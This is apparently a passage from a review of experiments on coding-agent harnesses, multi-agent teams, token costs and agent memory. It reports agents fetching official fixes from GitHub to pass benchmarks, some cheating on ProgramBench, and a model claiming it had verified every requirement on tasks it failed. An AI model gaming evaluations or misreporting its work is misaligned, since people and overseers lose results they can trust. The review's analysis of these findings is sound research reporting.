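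They then compared four of the models on 445 other tasks from the same benchmark. Averaged over those models, the scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Yet Claude Code sends about 20 times as much fixed text with every call (16,600 tokens against 800). Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

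One of Liu and Han's results shows how a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in one run, but in the next, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode. A researcher with only the second run would have reported a significant difference. Liu and Han also had to discard early runs in which agents could use the web, because in 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts the agent had downloaded the official fix from GitHub.

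The ranking of harnesses did sometimes depend on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other harnesses. When a reply reaches the length limit, Claude Code asks the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Thirty-four of OpenCode's attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement wasn't significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. A team that chose a harness based on results with one of these models could easily choose the wrong one for the other.

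Smaller experiments mostly agree on success rates but find larger differences in cost. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares models in three harnesses on a harder set of repository tasks and finds that the choice of harness mainly affects cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Success rates differed more for a model called Inkling, which scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi. Thirteen attempts failed because Pi and OpenCode ran JavaScript programs with a different version of Node from the one the grader used.

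Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that three harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points on 50 command-line tasks, but that OpenCode used 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The 40-fold figure is probably too high. With one of the two models, Goose's total works out to about 750 tokens per turn, against 26,000 for OpenCode. The instructions, the task and the conversation so far would be unlikely to fit in 750 tokens, so Goose's counter likely left out text that Goose sent repeatedly. By comparison, the largest cost ratio that Liu and Han measured was about 4.

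### Where the harness changes the outcome

On longer and less routine tasks, differences between harnesses can be much larger. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Opus therefore did better than Astra in OpenHands but worse in Pi. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that model rankings can reverse when the harness changes.

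Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so noise explains some of the difference. But it is unlikely to explain a drop of 17 tasks, because reruns in Liu and Han's experiment never changed a total by more than 3 tasks out of 45.

Judging from the run records, the cause may be that Pi's command line has no default time limit. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs got stuck waiting for a last command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra was less exposed because it set its own limits on more than half of its commands in Pi. In one matched case, Kimi K3 wrote an image-editing script that never exited. Pi waited until the 40-minute deadline and the run failed. openJiuwen, a general agent framework, stopped the command after five minutes and returned an error. The model then found its mistake and finished the task. An agent working on the double-charge bug could hang in the same way if its test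 command waited for a dead database.

OpenHands has the opposite problem. It ends a run when the agent repeats the same failing action, and this rule stopped 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi K3 didn't make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. It also got its best score on all three benchmarks with openJiuwen.

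No harness solved the problem of models reporting success on tasks they had failed. Kimi K3 in openJiuwen failed 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and in 35 of those it reported at the end that it had verified every requirement. openJiuwen asks the model to recheck its work before it finishes, but this request didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read. In one task, the model had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference image exactly. When asked to recheck, it repeated its own faulty check for seven more turns and again reported a perfect match, although the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

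Harnesses also matter more when the model has to build something large. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent using ten Qwen and DeepSeek models. On issue repair, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, and was only 0.6 with the strongest DeepSeek model. The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent must recreate a whole program from scratch, and only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode, by 7 to 9 points.

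One experiment added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time to test which parts of a harness help. Proper tools for reading and editing files raised the ProgramBench score by 3.5 to 4.6 points. Compressing old messages cut input tokens by more than half but lowered the score by 3.9 to 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost requirements it needed later.

Trimming can be essential, however, when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) restricted a model to 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. The version that shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled work solved 72 of 169 tasks, while the version that kept everything solved 43. Current models have much larger windows, so few companies would face such a tight limit.

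### How much depends on the framework and how much on the model

The share of score variation that comes from the framework rather than the model depends on which frameworks and models a researcher compares. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that harnesses caused 7.8 times as much variance in scores as models. But its three models were so evenly matched that switching between them changed the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. Including one weak model would have made the ratio very different. By contrast, in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark cited by Liu and Han, scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed and 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

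For routine issue repair with a strong model and a competently built harness, the evidence suggests that the choice of model affects the success rate more than the choice of harness. Switching harnesses usually changes the success rate by less than 5 points, which is hard to distinguish from the variation between reruns. Older models depended more on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% in a harness with more tools, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own harness. These figures come from different sources with different settings, but the pattern matches what Hu and colleagues found on repair tasks.

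Frameworks affect results much more when something in them breaks. The largest gaps in these experiments mostly came from specific faults, such as a missing patch tool, a command without a time limit or uncontrolled memory growth. This fits the maturity claim on memory and error handling. It also suggests that a company would learn more by looking for such faults in its own setup than by choosing the top-ranked framework. However, most of the 2026 evidence concerns finished harnesses, whose makers have already removed many faults. A team that builds its own agent on LangGraph or CrewAI could do noticeably worse, and none of these experiments tested either on repository work with a recent model.

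School-level questions can't fill this gap because each one fits in a single prompt and has one known answer. The agents in Rasheed and colleagues' study typically finished in 4 to 6 seconds. They had no repository to damage and no earlier decisions to remember, so the test barely exercised checkpoints, long-term memory or the ability to undo an action. Errors also have little chance to build up over a few model calls, whereas OpenHands averaged 69 steps per repair on SWE-bench Lite. Two frameworks could therefore get almost the same score on ARC and still differ greatly in how many bugs they fix.

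## Experiments on cost, speed and the number of agents

### Three meanings of scalability

Two frameworks that fix the same number of bugs can differ in cost and speed. Reviews call this scalability, but the word covers separate problems. A framework may have to handle longer tasks, such as a repair that takes 200 steps instead of 20. It may have to serve more users at once, as when a company receives 300 bug reports a day. Or a developer may put more agents on a single task, hoping to finish it sooner or get a better result.

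A framework can do well at one of these and badly at another. For example, a library that resends the whole conversation with every call may serve thousands of people with short questions but become too expensive on one long repair.

### How cost grows on long tasks

Accumulation memory makes long tasks expensive because every call resends the history. Leaving aside fixed instructions, n turns that each add m tokens require m·n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. With m = 2,000 and n = 50, the agent reads 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. A framework can limit this by capping the prompt at, say, 20,000 tokens and dropping older messages. The total then falls to 0.91 million tokens: 110,000 over the first ten turns, while the prompt grows to the cap, and 800,000 over the other 40.

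Prompt caching changes this comparison. When a call begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for that text. Noqta, a tutorial site, lists input for Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens. If cached text cost a tenth of that, with no extra charge for storing it, fifty turns with the full history would cost $3.45 instead of $25.50.

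The capped prompt may now be the more expensive option. A cache only lowers the price of the part of the new prompt that matches the old one from the beginning. If the framework drops the oldest message at every turn, the beginning keeps changing and the provider charges full price for the whole prompt. On the same assumptions, 50 turns would cost $8.29, more than twice as much as sending every message. The cap would only save money after about 170 turns. A framework can avoid much of this waste by trimming the prompt rarely and in large blocks.

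Even with caching, the cost of keeping a full history grows with roughly the square of the number of turns. Cached text takes up as much of the context window as any other text. Providers also keep it for a limited time, so they may charge full price for the history again if an agent waits hours for an engineer's approval.

### What the framework itself adds

Some of the delay comes from the framework rather than the conversation. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) measured this delay in *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* using MAFBench, a test suite that runs several existing benchmarks through one pipeline. They changed one design feature at a time, such as how a framework stores memory, requests a plan or connects agents, and kept the prompts and data the same. They also used the same model throughout, except in the planning tests, which they repeated with seven models. They reported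 no results on tool use because current frameworks leave the choice of tool to the model.

One experiment measured overhead by asking GPT-4o-mini "What is 2+2?" 50 times, both directly and through each of seven frameworks. The frameworks took between 1.3 and 117 times as long as a direct call. LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenAgents added little delay, while CrewAI, Agno and OpenAI's SDK added progressively more.

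The extreme case is Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulating social situations, which turns every input into a scene in a story. A "Game Master" describes the scene, the agent replies in character, and the Game Master decides what happened. In one logged run, the scene was a dimly lit room with the sum written on a sheet of paper. Concordia is designed for social simulation rather than software engineering, so the figure of 117 is irrelevant to industrial frameworks.

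The smaller multipliers don't apply to real work either. A model answers such a short question almost immediately, so any fixed delay is large by comparison. In a repair where tests run for minutes, an engineer would hardly notice the same delay unless the framework also made extra model calls.

CrewAI's planning feature does make an extra call. Before the model answers, it must write a plan in a fixed format that CrewAI can read. Orogat and colleagues compared this with a free-form plan and with no plan at all, using GSM8K, multiple-choice questions about common sense (CommonsenseQA) and 100 competition problems from a set called MATH. These are some of the results, in percent correct:

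| Model and questions | No plan | Fixed-format plan | Free-form plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 13.0 | 3.4 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-7B, CommonsenseQA | 69.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH | 80.0 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.2 | 80.7 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MATH | 86.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 86.5 | 90.8 | 84.2 |

The effect of planning ranged from a gain of about 15 points to a loss of just over 30. The largest losses came mainly from plans that broke the required format. CrewAI couldn't read these plans, so the task failed even if the reasoning was sound. Qwen-7B broke the format on 84.7% of the GSM8K questions, and GPT-OSS-20B did so on 49% of the MATH problems. Fixed-format planning also took 1.2 times as long as no planning for GPT-4.1 on MATH and 31 times as long for Llama-3.1-8B on CommonsenseQA.

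Formatting can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1 never broke the format and still lost 26 points on MATH. Orogat and colleagues suggest that a structured plan can interfere with the reasoning that follows. They recommend free-form plans by default, saying these preserved or improved accuracy in most settings. But in their full results, free-form planning lowered accuracy in 14 of 21 combinations of model and question set, by more than a point in 11 of them. A simpler explanation is that short questions rarely need a separate plan. These tests don't show whether one helps in a 70-step repair.

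GPT-4o-mini scored 86.5% on GSM8K without a plan, while the leading frameworks in Rasheed and colleagues' pipeline scored about 44% with the much newer GPT-5.2. This gap also strengthens the case that the pipeline had a fault.

### Many users at once

Orogat and colleagues kept the number of simultaneous requests fixed, so their overhead test doesn't show how a framework slows down as more users arrive. The other controlled experiments don't vary that number either, and published load tests of agent frameworks seem scarce.

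One MAFBench result suggests that such tests would be worthwhile. Throughput on the 2+2 question ranged from 8.9 requests per second to less than 0.01. The average number of requests in progress equals throughput times average delay. If that number stays the same, a 90-fold increase in delay (from 1.3 to 117) should reduce throughput to about 0.1 requests per second, but the reported figure is at least ten times lower. Perhaps Concordia couldn't process requests in parallel, or a few runs were extremely slow. Measuring the delay for a single user wouldn't have revealed this discrepancy.

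A company may reach its model provider's limits before the framework's. Orogat and colleagues couldn't test very long histories because of their provider's limits, such as 250,000 tokens per minute. Suppose the online shop company had the same limit, and its agent took 50 turns for each of 300 bug reports a day. With the full history in every call, the agent would read 765 million tokens a day, or about 531,000 per minute even if the work were spread evenly over 24 hours. With prompts capped at 20,000 tokens, it would read about 190,000 per minute, which is within the limit. Capping prompts can raise the bill when caching is available, but the company may still need to do it to stay within the limit, unless the provider doesn't count cached text.

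The machines that run the agents can fail too. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which a single shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. The engineers had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs, and they solved the problem by giving each agent its own lightweight virtual machine. All the agents were working on one problem, but a company running 100 separate bug repairs would place much the same demand on its machines, since each agent needs its own copy of the code and has to run tests.

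### How groups of agents reach agreement

When several agents share a task, the developer must decide which ones can message each other. MAFBench tests the effect of this choice with AgentsNet, a benchmark that places 4 to 100 agents in a network where each can message only its neighbors. In one task, every agent must choose a color different from its neighbors'. In another, called consensus, all agents must agree on one value. In large groups, success ranged from above 90% to below 30%, depending on the task and the shape of the network.

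Coloring worked well in networks where a few agents have many connections, with a score of 0.97 for 100 agents. An agent needs to know only its neighbors' colors, so adding distant agents barely affects the difficulty of its task. But consensus failed in the same networks. Information had to pass through many agents, and clusters of agents settled on different values and kept them. Consensus succeeded consistently only when every agent could message every other, and it then took three rounds regardless of group size. Token use still rose steeply, from 24,000 for 4 agents to 2.6 million for 100, because each agent had more messages to read.

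Software projects involve both kinds of coordination. Two agents that edit neighboring files have to avoid breaking each other's work, which resembles coloring. All agents have to use the same format for order numbers, which resembles consensus, and a shared document may establish that format more cheaply than messages. Orogat and colleagues simulated these networks themselves because existing frameworks don't support repeated exchanges between agents in arbitrary networks. The results can help a developer design a team, but they don't show which framework coordinates agents best.

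The job titles that role-based frameworks give agents seem to have little effect by themselves. On five data science tasks, telling the agent it was an engineer, a researcher or a data analyst barely changed its scores. Detailed instructions helped much more, raising the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 37 to about 67 on a dataset called WiFi. But the instructions also named suitable types of model to train, which was part of the solution. Some agents with these instructions predicted Yelp star ratings perfectly, which suggests that the answer had leaked into the data.

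### One agent against several

The best evidence on when a team of agents beats a single agent comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents had the same tools, prompts and total limit on iterations, so each agent in a team was allowed fewer iterations than an agent working alone.

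There were four team designs. Independent agents worked separately, and another agent combined their answers without checking them. Decentralized agents debated with each other. In a centralized team, an orchestrating agent assigned the work and reviewed it. A hybrid team had the same structure, but the workers also sent some messages directly to each other.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team |
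|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| GitHub issues (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read regulatory news, another can read company filings and a third can read operations reports, and the orchestrator combines their findings. Crafting an object in Minecraft does not divide this way, since a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the object. In a typical team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the object, although only the crafting needed its own agent. The messages between them used up part of a fixed budget and conveyed only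 a summary of what each agent knew.

For software engineering, the result is less clear than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues used only 20 GitHub issues with eight models, a total of 160 attempts per design. The hybrid team fell short of the single agent by about two attempts, which could easily be chance. The independent team fell short by about 12, which is more likely to be a real difference. No team design improved on the single agent, and at equal performance the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. The paper also describes total tokens as matched, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. For issue repair, the experiment gives a company no reason to pay for a team of agents.

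Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This makes sense, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement while coordination overhead stays the same. But the exact threshold is unreliable, because they calculate it from two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two of the benchmarks also fit the rule badly. Decentralized teams helped slightly on office tasks, even though the single agent was already well above the threshold. Centralized teams did much worse than the single agent on command-line tasks, where it was below the threshold.

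The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add little. The full formula correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the held-out combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks, so a team with a different kind of task should be cautious about relying on it.

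The paper reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of extra work based on the tokens in each trace. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

A later experiment on web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), varied the number of agents in a team. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Total tokens, which determine what a company pays, kept rising as the team grew, so smaller teams cost less. Tokens per agent don't show whether a larger team built a better application or finished sooner.

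### Teams of 16 and 1,000 agents

Unlike Kim and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's large projects test whether a team of agents can complete work that would take one agent far too long, and they don't hold the budget fixed.

In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. They had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository, which stopped other agents from claiming it.

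This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one large task. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files.

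Even with every optimization turned on, the finished compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with optimizations turned off. Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones.

In August 2026, Anthropic used dozens of agents to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing a proof that a computer can check line by line. The agents finished in 11 days and wrote about 6 billion tokens. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean.

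Several conditions made this work easy to divide. The mathematics already existed, and Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who was formalizing the same theorem, confirms that the agents followed a written account from 1995. The agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of every statement and the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a statement or ask which ones were ready to prove. Each proof had its own file, and an agent could use a theorem without reading its proof. The team's attempts before it adopted this platform had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state.

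The work was also unusually easy to check. Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so one agent's faulty proof couldn't become part of another's work. Agents could still waste days trying to prove a false statement, so other agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began. Anthropic reports that this caught several false statements early. People wrote the one-line statement of the final theorem, so they could verify the goal without reading 13 million lines.

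In November, Martin described a second run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the result in 28.7 hours. The agents ran on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 and coordinated through Git and an ordinary shared database instead of Prove2Me. Specialized coordination software may therefore matter less as models improve.

This run was about nine times as fast, but the number of agents explains only part of that. The agents wrote a third as many tokens in total, and they started with a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the earlier project. They produced about 70 million tokens per hour, against 23 million in the first run. Since there were at least ten times as many agents, each wrote less than a third as much per hour on average. Many of them may have been waiting for work or for Lean to finish checking.

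Few software tasks meet these conditions. The double-charge bug takes a handful of steps that depend on each other, so a single agent should handle it at least as well as a team. The company's 300 daily reports are mostly independent, so the company can give each one to a separate agent without much coordination. A team makes more sense for a task like moving the whole shop to a new programming language, where the old program can serve as a reference, as GCC did. Even then, a test suite is a weaker check than Lean, because code can pass every test and still contain a bug that nobody tested for.

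## Experiments on memory

In the experiments on cost and coordination, the information agents needed was mostly in the prompt or the repository. In a company, an agent also depends on decisions made earlier in the same run or in previous runs, and people change those decisions.

### How each design stores and returns a rule

Suppose an agent is rewriting the shop's payment code over 60 turns. At turn 3 the engineer writes, "Retry a failed payment three times." At turn 30, after another double charge, the engineer writes, "From now on, ask the customer to pay again instead." At turn 50 the agent starts on gift cards and needs the rule for failed payments.

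With accumulation memory, the prompt at turn 50 contains both rules in order, and the model has to infer that the second replaces the first. It may fail to do so because the code from the first 30 turns still follows the old rule. If the framework drops the oldest messages to save space, it removes the old rule before the new one, which helps here but would do harm if nobody had changed the rule. Summaries can also bring the old rule back. A summary from turn 25 may list three retries under "project rules", and the next summary may copy that line but omit the remark from turn 30.

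With retrieval memory, the framework splits the messages into chunks and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. At turn 50 the agent searches for what the code should do when a payment fails. The framework computes an embedding q for the query, compares it with each stored embedding d by cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), and returns the k chunks with the highest scores. The score doesn't depend on when a message was written. The old rule mentions a failed payment and the new one doesn't, so the old rule will probably rank higher. If k is 1, the agent gets only the old rule. A larger k would probably return both, but the model can't identify the current one unless the framework attaches dates.

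Hybrid memory sends the most recent turns in full, along with chunks retrieved from older ones. At turn 31, the new rule is still among the recent turns, though the framework may also retrieve the old rule. By turn 50, a ten-turn window no longer includes the new rule, so the agent depends on retrieval to find it.

Some memory products try to correct stored facts when a new one arrives. According to *PROJECTMEM* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, Mem0 uses a model to decide whether the new fact adds to, updates or deletes an old one. Zep keeps facts in a graph and invalidates a link when a model classifies newer information as contradicting it. Both products depend on the model detecting the conflict, but in STALE, a test that *PROJECTMEM* cites, leading models and memory frameworks often missed conflicts that a later observation only implied. The engineer's second message could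 be such a case, since it never mentions retries.

### Four abilities and how to test them

Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, introduced MemoryAgentBench, which has 2,071 questions. Most of its texts are longer than 100,000 tokens. The agent receives each text in pieces, with an instruction to memorize them, and answers questions after the last piece. The benchmark tests four abilities:

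- Accurate retrieval: finding the right passage for a question, for example in a long chat history.
- Test-time learning: picking up a skill within a session, without further training. The agent reads labeled examples of bank customers' questions and then sorts new ones into 77 categories.
- Long-range understanding: combining information from across a text of at least 100,000 tokens, for example to summarize a novel.
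- Selective forgetting: revising, overwriting or removing information when something contradicts it. The agent reads numbered facts, some of which conflict, and its instructions say that higher numbers are newer. Single-hop questions ask for one fact. Multi-hop questions link several, such as where a person's spouse died.

The forgetting test measures only correction. An agent can get full marks while keeping every outdated fact in its store, so a good score doesn't show that it can delete anything.

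GPT-5-mini, with a 400,000-token window and no memory system, had the best overall score, 60.6. Most of the memory systems ran on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and none of the 15 systems tested on it beat the 42.2 it scored using only its own window. Plain keyword search scored 41.5, while Zep scored 24.0 and Mem0 21.1. To save money, Hu and colleagues gave these two products larger pieces of text on some tasks, which probably lowered their scores. Hu and colleagues conclude that most retrieval systems beat the plain model at accurate retrieval, but only five of 12 do in their results.

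Multi-hop forgetting was the hardest test. GPT-5-mini answered 28% of the questions correctly, and no other entry in the main comparison exceeded 7%. A separate check with the reasoning model o4-mini suggests that the size of the context window was not the main problem. The model answered 80% correctly when the list of facts was 6,000 tokens long and 14% at 32,000 tokens, although both lists fit easily in its window.

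### Four frameworks on one small model

MAFBench, the suite that produced the overhead and planning results, applies the same benchmark to the frameworks' built-in memory. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026), the retitled version of its paper, compares CrewAI, Agno, LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK. All four used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, except in one check with Claude Haiku 4.5. The number after some names is the size of the recent-message window.

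| Framework and memory | Retrieval | Learning | Long-range | Forgetting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, retrieval | 21.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| LangGraph, retrieval | 33.2 | 11.4 | 30.4 | 20.2 | 23.8 |
| Agno, accumulation | 19.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| OpenAI SDK, accumulation, 50 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| OpenAI SDK, accumulation, 8,192 | 33.9 | 20.7 | 27.5 | 0.4 | 20.6 |
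| LangGraph, hybrid, 512 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| LangGraph, hybrid, 1,024 | 43.6 | 28.9 | 20.4 | 0.1 | 23.3 |
| LangGraph, retrieval, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7 | 26.2 | 46.8 | 16.5 | 30.8 |

Hybrid memory did best at retrieval and learning, by a wide margin. The learning result makes sense because an agent that sorts questions into categories needs many examples at once. The OpenAI SDK's learning score rose from 1.2 to 20.7 as its window grew, but its retrieval score was only slightly higher with a window of 8,192 (33.9) than with one of 1,024 (32.3).

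The result for long-range understanding is weaker. Retrieval alone scored 30.4, averaged over a test on detective novels and a test on summaries. On the detective questions, LangGraph scored 40.8 both with retrieval alone and with a hybrid window of 1,024, and the OpenAI SDK scored 45.1 with its largest window. Retrieval's lead therefore comes entirely from the summary test, where every score is a multiple of ten and most are zero. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o-mini scored 28.9 on summaries and even keyword search scored 19.0, so the scoring in MAFBench may be at fault.

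No framework scored above 4.5 on multi-hop forgetting. Chance errors at each link would be enough to explain this. LangGraph with retrieval answered 36% of single-hop questions correctly, so with the same independent chance at each of three links, it would get 0.36³, or about 5%, of the linked questions right. Orogat and colleagues attribute the failure to append-only memory, because none of the frameworks has a built-in way to revise or remove a fact. A developer can write code that deletes an entry, but the code also has to identify which entry a new fact replaces.

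A larger window doesn't solve this, because it can bring back the old fact along with the new one. But that can't fully explain the scores near zero. When the OpenAI SDK's window doubled from 512 to 1,024, its single-hop score fell from 28.7 to 0.0, and at 8,192 it was 0.8. The 8,192 window should have held most of the shortest list, on which GPT-4o answered 92% of single-hop questions in the original benchmark. Possible causes of the collapse include empty answers, a scoring fault, or earlier questions in the session pushing the facts out of the window.

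The experiment doesn't test how these frameworks would perform with a current model and a long window. The largest window was 8,192 tokens because longer prompts exceeded the provider's rate limits, although gpt-oss-20b accepts about 130,000. Each configuration ran only once, and the suite cost about $300 even with this cheap model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, retrieval-only LangGraph improved most at long-range understanding. Its average for accurate retrieval hardly changed, although its score rose from 63.3 to 82.5 on questions about events in novels and fell from 24.0 to 8.0 on questions that link several documents. Its score for multi-hop forgetting fell from 4.5 to 4.0.

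### What compaction keeps and drops

When an agent's history approaches the context limit, a framework can have a model summarize it and then continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as the dominant approach in recent agent frameworks, which often compact long before the window is full because models use very long inputs less well. The method in *CompactionRL* (2026) keeps the latest turns word for word alongside the summary. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to decide when to compact, and keeps the original task unchanged.

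*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested five compaction methods in OpenCode, triggering them at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at reproducing research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens instead of 260,000 or more. No method beat an ordinary summary by the working model, not even one that also saved the full history to a file that the agent could reopen. Claude Opus 4.6 did as well when the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its summaries, but GPT-5.4 dropped from 0.59 to 0.43 with summaries by a cheaper model.

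Summaries can leave out rules the agent was given, which task scores don't show. On ProgramBench, the prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93, although the summarizing model was told to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.73. Losing a rule doesn't necessarily change what the agent does. In these runs, lost rules can't have started the cheating, because it began before the first summary.

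Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. A language model judged that the summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. For the payment rewrite, a summary would probably keep the new retry rule but could easily lose an instruction not to touch the refund code. A framework could reduce this risk by storing the user's instructions separately and adding them to the prompt after every compaction. Keeping only the original task, as in *AutoCompact*, would preserve the ProgramBench rules but not an instruction given at turn 30.

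Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger losses in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway through, and had 12 models compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then finished only 56.7% of the tasks on average across the 12 models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of them.

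These conditions are harsher than ordinary use. The coding histories averaged 8,800 tokens for a whole run, far too short for a framework to compact in practice. The agent also had no more steps left than the successful run had needed, so a single detour could make it fail. The experiment is better evidence about which tasks compaction harms most. Averaged over the 12 models, the agent finished 74% of the coding tasks but only 43% of the web searches.

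Much of this difference is due to the repository, which keeps a record of the agent's work. When Chen and colleagues interrupted coding runs three-quarters of the way through and gave the agent no summary, it still finished 71.9% of them from the partly edited code. A summary raised this to 86.1%. At the one-quarter point, where there was less finished work to build on, the summary didn't help (64.0% with it and 66.7% without). A web search leaves no such record, so the agent loses whatever the summary omits.

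### Notes from earlier runs

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tests a simple case of memory between runs. A project has two login modules that look equally valid. The team has approved one, but the code doesn't record which, and a later session has to choose one to import. Without memory, a frontier model and the smaller Claude Haiku both chose the wrong module in all five trials. With the decision in memory, neither ever did. The models described the choice as a tie, but their consistent errors suggest a default preference rather than random guessing. If the team had approved the other module, memory might have made no difference in this test, though a model still can't reliably infer an arbitrary decision it hasn't been given.

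Selecting useful notes is harder when the history is long. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired 555 repair tasks with earlier work from the same repositories. They tested Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 344 of these tasks. The agent solved the earlier tasks in order, a memory system selected useful information to store, and the agent then tried the new task. They blocked web access because the agent often used it to find the official fixes, solving 93% of the tasks with unrestricted access and 73% without it.

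On 133 tasks that it usually failed, the agent solved 35.3% without memory and 41.6% with a memory system called A-Mem and a long repository history. Memory added 13.2 points on tasks where it helped and lost 6.9 points on tasks where it hurt, for a net gain of 6.3 points. Chen, Liu and colleagues trace most of the harm to agents that reused a memory without checking whether it still applied. For example, an agent might copy an old repair after someone has rewritten the code.

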